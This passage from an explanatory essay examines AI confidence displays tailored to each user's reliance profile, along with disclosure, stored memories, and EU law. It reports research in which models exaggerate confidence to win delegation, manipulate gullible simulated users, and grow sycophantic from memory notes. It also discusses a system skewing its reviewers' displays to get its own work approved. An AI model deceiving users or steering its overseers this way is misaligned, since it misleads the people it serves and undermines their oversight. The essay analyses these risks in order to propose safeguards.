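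Disclosure and a right to opt out make the biggest moral difference. A screen could show "Model confidence: 70%" next to "Adjusted for how you usually read these figures: 51%". The second figure would no longer misstate the AI's confidence, because it is clearly labelled as an adjustment. A doctor who chose this display would be managing her own beliefs, like someone who sets her watch five minutes fast.

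A right to opt out protects people less if an employer expects them to keep the adjustment on. The people who rely on the AI too much may be the ones who see no need for help. The display also affects patients, who have not been asked.

### Whether people notice

Informed consent matters more if people cannot detect an altered figure. Li, Yang and colleagues tested whether people can detect one, using 126 participants who identified American cities from photographs. The AI was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. After ten photographs, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

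Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right. Only 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI and 26.2% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three options. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but behavior did. People with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice.

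The test was very hard, though, because participants were not told the correct answers, and even with them, nobody could reliably detect a ten-point difference from ten cases. With more cases, feedback and much larger distortions, most people in *Learning to Trust* learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI. The paper suggests that designers might be able to tolerate more miscalibration if people can correct for it, and could focus on helping them do so. But its AIs followed a fixed pattern, while a tailored display can change as the person learns.

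That difference matters most if someone misuses the profile. Suppose the trusting doctor sees 80% for diagnoses that are right 70% of the time, because the company wants her to feel 90% sure. If she learns the outcomes, she will be disappointed, and her baseline trust will fall. A fixed exaggeration would gradually lose its effect, but a system that kept her profile up to date could show her 90% and then 95%, until she stopped paying attention to the figure. A figure altered to give her an accurate belief causes no such disappointment, so she has little reason to suspect that anyone has changed it.

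Li and Yin report that people generally failed to detect anything wrong with the altered explanations. They infer this from participants' ratings of qualities such as transparency, usefulness and trust, which did not differ significantly between altered and standard explanations. They do not report asking participants directly whether anything seemed odd. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with.

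A company could not rely on satisfaction surveys to find out whether a tailored display was harming people. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

### Whether the correction survives disclosure

Disclosure may solve the moral problem by making the correction useless. If the trusting doctor knows that the system has lowered 70% to 51%, she can undo the change and read 70% as 84%, as she would have without the correction. She might instead accept that she tends to overestimate the AI and use the adjusted figure as intended. A vague notice that the system "adapts to you" could be worse than either, because she would know that the figures were unreliable but not in which direction.

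Disclosure should weaken cues less. A ten-second pause still gives the doctor time to think even if she knows why it is there, and a good reason for doubt remains valid. But she might resent being singled out and pay less attention to both.

In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues came close to testing disclosure. They told another 126 people at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and also told them whether each answer was right during the ten practice photographs. This time, 76.2% correctly identified the underconfident AI and 73.8% the overconfident one, so about a quarter still contradicted what the researchers had told them.

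| AI's confidence | Accuracy gain from AI, no disclosure | Accuracy gain from AI, disclosure and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Knowing about the problem did not significantly improve people's decisions. With the overconfident AI, the study's measure of over-reliance fell from 41% to 32%, but its measure of under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%. People also trusted the AI's accuracy less, although its accuracy had not changed. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may see an overconfident AI as they would an arrogant colleague, and an underconfident one as lacking skill.

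The experiment does not settle what would happen with a personal correction. The notice described an error that was the same for everyone in the group, attributed it to the AI, and offered no better figure. A personal notice would tell the doctor that her own reading was at fault and that the system had tried to help. She might find that more useful or more insulting. The researchers also provided disclosure and feedback together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. A proper test would compare the same personal correction with and without disclosure, and include a group that saw both the original and adjusted figures.

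### When the user oversees the AI

The person reading the confidence figure may also be responsible for supervising the AI. For example, a programmer might review code written by an AI and decide whether to approve it. If she is too suspicious, a tailored display could show her a higher confidence figure or a supporting explanation, which could prevent her from rejecting good code. But it also means a system can make her more likely to approve its own work.

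Even a well-intentioned correction could weaken a safeguard. Suppose two reviewers must both approve each piece of code, and they read confidence figures as the trusting and distrustful doctors do. With accurate figures, the trusting reviewer approves everything, while the distrustful one blocks any code with model confidence below 77%. If tailored figures lead both to approve anything above 60%, code with 70% model confidence now passes, although 30% of it is faulty. The organization may have depended on the distrustful reviewer's caution without realizing it. If it wants a 77% standard, it would do better to set that standard openly than to rely on a reviewer misreading the figures.

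The danger is greater if the system learns from approvals. Rewarding it for correct final decisions favors displays that lead reviewers to reject bad work, but rewarding it for approvals favors whatever display persuades each reviewer, even when the work is bad. No one would have to intend this, as the case of the model that learned to target 2% of its users shows.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied an AI with a similar incentive. In their game, a user sees an AI's stated confidence and either delegates a task to it or does the work herself. The AI earns a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. If she does the work herself, she doesn't learn whether the AI would have succeeded. The researchers gave a language model this role and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task, so exaggeration could not be an honest mistake.

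The language model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that, according to its own information, it would probably fail. It exaggerated more often when the user had more faith in its honesty or ability. Mathematically, this can benefit the AI in the game because a trusting user is more likely to attribute a failure to bad luck, so a false claim does less damage to the AI's reputation. A corrective display would instead lower the confidence figure shown to trusting users.

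Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chance of success. When asked directly, it was overconfident by 9.6 percentage points on average. In the game, its overconfidence doubled to 19.2 points. Its confidence also became less informative, because the difference between its average confidence on right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

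Knowing about this behavior would only partly help a user. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who took the language model's reports in the original game at face value would lose 68% of the possible benefit from delegating. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model exaggerated, because its reports no longer distinguished the tasks it could do from those it could not. The formula for tailored figures does less damage in this respect. For someone with positive confidence sensitivity, it keeps the figures in the same order, so a person who knew the adjustment could recover the model confidence.

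These results make the danger to oversight plausible, but they don't show it happening. The user in *The Confidence Game* was a mathematical rule, and the researchers told the language model what that user believed and rewarded the model for delegation. Li and Yin's participants were real people, but the researchers chose the goals and used models of average behavior. None of these experiments involved an AI that used a real supervisor's reliance profile to win approval for its own work.

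An organization could reduce the risk by not letting the system under review choose what its reviewers see. A separate system could select the cues and learn from independently checked results instead of reviewers' approvals. Reviewers could also see the model's unaltered confidence, with any personal adjustment shown beside it and labeled separately.

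## What changes when the reliance profile is kept

A system could delete its estimate of a doctor's reliance when she logs off, or keep it for months. Deleting the estimate leaves little for anyone to misuse, but the system must then test her again each shift. If each test used two questions with planted errors, she would see 400 of these errors in a year of 200 shifts.

Keeping the estimate also lets the system measure reliance over a longer period, and so more precisely. The earlier example, where the AI was wrong 20% of the time, required nearly 500 recommendations. A doctor who sees 30 patients a shift would need about 16 shifts to reach that number.

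But a precise estimate of past behavior may not match current behavior. Suppose every shift includes ten wrong recommendations, and a doctor accepts 60% of them for five shifts. Then an alarming mistake makes her more careful, and she accepts only 20%. The table compares three ways of using her record.

| Method | Estimate before the change | After one careful shift | After three careful shifts |
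|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all shifts | 60% | 53% | 45% |
| Each shift counts half as much as the next | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Latest shift only | 60% | 20% | 20% |

An estimate from the latest shift alone is the most current, but with ten observations its margin of error is about 30 percentage points. Averaging over all shifts, with each given half the weight of the one after it, reduces the margin to about 18 points in the long run. The best choice depends on how quickly people's reliance changes.

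### How stable reliance is

The direct evidence covers only minutes of use. In the larger experiment of the 2024 study by Swaroop and colleagues, early over-reliance predicted later over-reliance. The test statistics imply that about 69% of people without a timer and 67% of those with one stayed on the same side of the median from the first ten minutes to the last ten, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About a third therefore changed groups within 20 minutes, although some may have done so only because each estimate was based on so few wrong recommendations.

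Part of the stability may also come from the display. Some participants always saw the advice first, some always answered first, and others got a random mix that included questions without advice. Under time pressure, people who always saw the advice first over-relied on it more than the other two groups did. The researchers seem to have combined all three groups when they tested stability, so some people may have looked consistent only because they kept getting the same kind of assistance.

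In the smaller experiment, people who started without a timer began working faster once they had one. They kept the faster habits after the timer disappeared.

Swaroop and colleagues (2025) expect over-reliance to vary with the task, the form of assistance and how willing a person is to engage that day. They conclude that a system would have to relearn a person's over-reliance for each new task. They did not test this, since their participants did one task, once. No published study seems to have followed individuals' reliance for months, or checked whether a profile from one task predicts behavior on another. A hospital that used a profile from X-ray reading to tailor advice on prescriptions would be guessing that the profile still applied.

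Longer records of AI use exist, but they measure things other than reliance. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined large collections of real chatbot conversations and found no sign that users converge on an expert way of working. It suggests treating chatbot use as a habit that designers can shape. If reliance is also a habit, a profile might stay accurate until something disrupts the habit, but this is speculation, because the study did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers.

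### What assistants store about users

Commercial assistants already keep information between conversations. According to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, ChatGPT has two memory settings. One uses saved memories, which are details that users have explicitly asked it to keep, such as their name, favorite color or dietary preferences. The other lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, so a user who once mentioned liking Thai food might get Thai suggestions when asking about lunch. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes a personal finance feature, added by OpenAI in June 2026, that lets users connect their accounts and save "financial memories".

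None of these examples is an estimate of how readily someone accepts advice. No developer seems to have announced that its assistant stores or uses such an estimate, and a memory feature is not evidence that an assistant does. A chat history might show how often a user challenged an answer, but it would rarely show which answers were wrong or what the user did afterward.

Information that ChatGPT remembers about a user can end up in many places. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* tells users who want to delete it to remove both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, along with any copies in the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files, connected apps or anywhere else. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Users who want to avoid memory can open a temporary chat, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

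OpenAI may also use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user has left that setting on. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* adds that, by default, the company does not train on content from its team, enterprise and education customers.

A reliance profile would be harder to delete than a stated preference, such as a favorite color, because the system infers it from the user's choices. There is no sentence to find and remove, and a system that deleted the profile but kept the record of those choices could calculate it again.

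### Stored information and sycophancy

Stored information about a user can change the AI's advice as well as the confidence display. One risk is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, with each message written to invite undeserved agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases in every model ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points. A profile of a different person made little difference.

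Without any profile, the models also agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that showed little openness to other views, compared with 14% of messages that showed a lot. An assistant with this tendency would correct overconfident people less often than others, even though they may have more need of correction.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how data from real conversations changed the personal advice that five models gave. The conversations came from 38 American college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and made 90 queries on average. Memory profiles were associated with a 45% increase in overly agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 33% increase from Claude Sonnet 4. They made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, so memory does not always increase sycophancy.

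The way a system summarizes past conversations can make the problem worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated chats in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full chat or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context.

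| Information from the earlier chat | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Bensal and colleagues put most of the blame on the extraction step, which kept short snippets of what the user had said and dropped the corrections. With Mem0, whether the assistant had supported or criticized the user's misconception made almost no difference on the moral dilemmas. When the user admitted the mistake, however, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Inaccurate notes did harm, but when the user had been right, notes led models to correct 72% to 87% of their own mistakes on the moral dilemmas.

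*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports a similar effect on factual questions, where adding an incorrect user memory made models more likely to give the wrong answer. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies AI agents that write their own notes. An agent might accept a user's false claim and save it, then rely on the note in a later chat where it can no longer see the original conversation.

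A reliance profile could lose context in the same way. "Accepts wrong advice" might accurately summarize one night shift, but a system that stored only those words would leave out that the doctor was covering for two absent colleagues.

None of these experiments measured whether people followed the advice, so they provide no direct evidence about over-reliance. But they do reveal a problem with the usual rates for measuring it, which count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects bronchitis, and an assistant that has stored her earlier opinions agrees with her. The rates exclude this case, even though the assistant has made her more confident in a mistake. Sycophantic advice could therefore lead her to make more errors without changing her measured over-reliance.

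### Personal details and people's decisions

Rahman and colleagues tested whether personal information makes advice more influential. In their experiment, 240 American investors ranked three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks that could defensibly be ranked in any order, and assigned the AI a ranking to defend regardless of the participant's own.

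For half of the participants, the AI connected its arguments to details of their lives, such as their job, income, household and values. Separately, it matched its speaking style to the personality of half the participants in each group. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

Using personal details raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking. Not all of the extra changes were toward the AI's ranking. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average change in ranking rose by 0.70, but the average movement toward the AI's ranking rose by only 0.50. Ratings of how likely people were to invest in each stock moved toward the AI's ranking by the same amount with and without personal details. Matching the participant's personality had no significant effect after correction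 for multiple tests.

People who received the personal arguments did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. They changed their rankings more often, even though they noticed the tailoring and said the AI had influenced them more. Measuring only self-reported trust would not have revealed this effect.

The experiment shows that personal details can change decisions, but it did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance, because no ranking was wrong. The choices were hypothetical, and the personal details came from a questionnaire in the same session rather than from months of stored conversations. The AI had no estimate of how readily each person accepted advice. Participants with less investment experience changed their rankings more often than experienced ones (52.0% vs. 38.6%), but the difference was not significant after correction.

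### Training on users' approval

An older experiment comes closer to showing what a model might do with evidence of over-reliance. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes the model mentioned earlier that learned to target 2% of its users. It was a small Llama model acting as a therapist for simulated patients. The targeted patients' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Only these patients gave positive feedback when the model encouraged harmful behavior.

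A stored reliance profile would show, more directly than hints in people's backgrounds, which of them would reward bad advice. But the patients in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided which ones would reward bad advice, so the experiment does not show how often real users would.

The attempted remedies were also unreliable. Adding ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behavior only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led the model to learn subtler manipulation.

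### Who could use a profile

The person a reliance profile describes has the best claim to it. A doctor might learn from hers that she accepts most of the AI's wrong advice about skin complaints but carefully checks its advice about chest complaints. She could then take more time over advice about skin complaints, without the system changing anything on her screen.

An employer could combine profiles to find out where staff need training, but might also use them to judge individuals. Short records are a poor basis for that. Suppose 200 doctors each see ten wrong recommendations, and every doctor has the same 30% chance of accepting each one. By luck alone, nine or ten doctors would accept at least six, and five or six would accept none. A manager who ranked the doctors would mistake these chance differences for differences in how careful they are.

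Judging staff this way would also change the behavior it measures. A doctor who knew that accepting wrong advice could harm her career might reject more advice, both right and wrong. Her over-reliance rate would then fall, but her patients would receive worse care.

A seller could use a profile to find compliant customers. Suppose 100 of the seller's 1,000 customers accept 60% of poor offers, and the other 900 accept 10%. Sending a poor offer to everyone would produce 150 sales. Sending it only to the compliant group would produce 60 sales from a tenth of the messages, and the customers most likely to complain would never see it.

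A seller that records users' first answers, the AI's advice and users' final answers has most of what it needs to build a reliance profile, whatever it originally collected the data for. It would not need a questionnaire or planted errors. Rahman and colleagues point out that asking people for their opinion before giving advice shows who could move furthest toward that advice. In their experiment, people who started further from the AI's ranking moved further toward it, even though they considered its advice less correct. Part of this is automatic, since someone who already agrees with the AI cannot move any closer.

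### Safeguards for a stored profile

Letting people see and correct their profiles is an obvious start, but research on memory suggests that the correction has to change the stored record. In tests on one model, *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* found that fixing the saved note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation.

Correcting an estimate of reliance is harder than correcting a fact. A user can tell when her profile gives the wrong job title, but if it describes her as relying too much on the AI, she may disagree either because the system is wrong or because she has not noticed her own habit. A good correction tool would show her the cases behind the estimate so she could dispute particular ones. She might point out, for example, that a recommendation counted as wrong was reasonable given what doctors knew at the time. She should also be able to ask for a new test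 or turn the tailoring off.

Seeing the profile may not be enough, since Rahman and colleagues' participants noticed the tailoring and still changed their rankings more. The researchers propose showing which outcome the AI is promoting, whose goal that outcome serves, and how personal information changed the argument. They also suggest showing an unpersonalized version alongside the personalized one, which for a confidence display would mean putting the model's confidence next to the adjusted figure.

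An expiry date would limit the damage from old errors, but no study shows how long a profile should last. For now, a designer could give recent decisions more weight and start a new profile whenever the task or the AI model changes. A new model could make the old profile misleading, because a doctor's caution toward a weak system might be under-reliance on a better one.

Limiting a profile to certain tasks would stop it from affecting decisions it does not describe. *PersistBench* (2026), a test for stored information in general, identifies questions that deserve a neutral, factual answer and counts a response as a failure if the user's stored beliefs or traits influence it. By that standard, a reliance profile might affect when a doctor sees an explanation, but should never affect which diagnosis the AI recommends.

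Any system that alters the model's confidence before displaying it should log both the original and displayed figures for every decision. Without both, nobody could later work out whether a doctor rejected good advice because of her own judgment or because her screen showed 51% instead of 70%. The log should be separate from the profile, because an investigator may need the figures long after the estimate of the doctor's habits should have expired.

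Finally, someone has to check calibration for each person, since opposite errors can cancel out when results are pooled. The system could occasionally ask the doctor how likely she thinks a diagnosis is to be right, then compare her answers with the outcomes. Comparing the displayed confidence with accuracy would not be enough, because an altered figure is supposed to differ from accuracy. If the doctor said 70% for 30 diagnoses, the share that were right would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. This check could detect a badly wrong profile within weeks, but detecting a small error would take hundreds of cases.

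### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines profiling in Article 4 as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behavior. A stored estimate of how a named doctor uses AI advice would almost certainly count as profiling. The regulation does not mention reliance profiles, so the last column of the table is interpretation.

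| GDPR article | What the text requires | How it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Organizations must collect data for specified purposes, keep it accurate, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require | A hospital that built profiles to choose warnings might not be free to reuse them in staff appraisals |
| 15 and 16 | People can obtain their personal data and have errors corrected | A doctor could ask for her estimated over-reliance rate and dispute it |
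| 21 | People can object to processing, including profiling, that an organization justifies by the public interest or its own legitimate interests | The hospital might have to stop tailoring her display unless it had compelling grounds to continue |
| 22 | With some exceptions, people have a right not to face solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Automatic dismissal would probably count, but an extra warning on a screen probably would not |

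Having a manager sign the final decision might not be enough for an employer to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a reliance score that largely determines who keeps their job. Where Article 22 applies, Article 15 also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

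Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

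A seller that exaggerated its AI's confidence to push compliant customers into ruinous investments might break the first ban. The second ban doesn't list a tendency to over-rely as a vulnerability, so it would fit better if the seller targeted people in financial difficulty. A hospital that secretly showed a doctor 51% when the AI's confidence was 70% would be deceiving her, but a regulator might struggle to apply either ban if the change improved her decisions and harmed nobody.

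Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and decide not to use it. The article does not require anyone to measure individuals' reliance, and general training or warnings might be enough. Tailored cues could help a developer comply. An undisclosed change to the confidence figure would be harder to defend, because it would misstate the output the doctor has to interpret, even if the purpose was to correct her interpretation.

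Employers that use profiles to judge staff could face further duties. The act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior as high-risk, and Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. It also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The act does not specifically require those logs to record both model confidence and displayed confidence.

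The high-risk rules do not apply yet because an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as staff monitoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would probably include many diagnostic aids. Until then, the GDPR and Article 5 of the AI Act are the main EU limits on a stored reliance profile.
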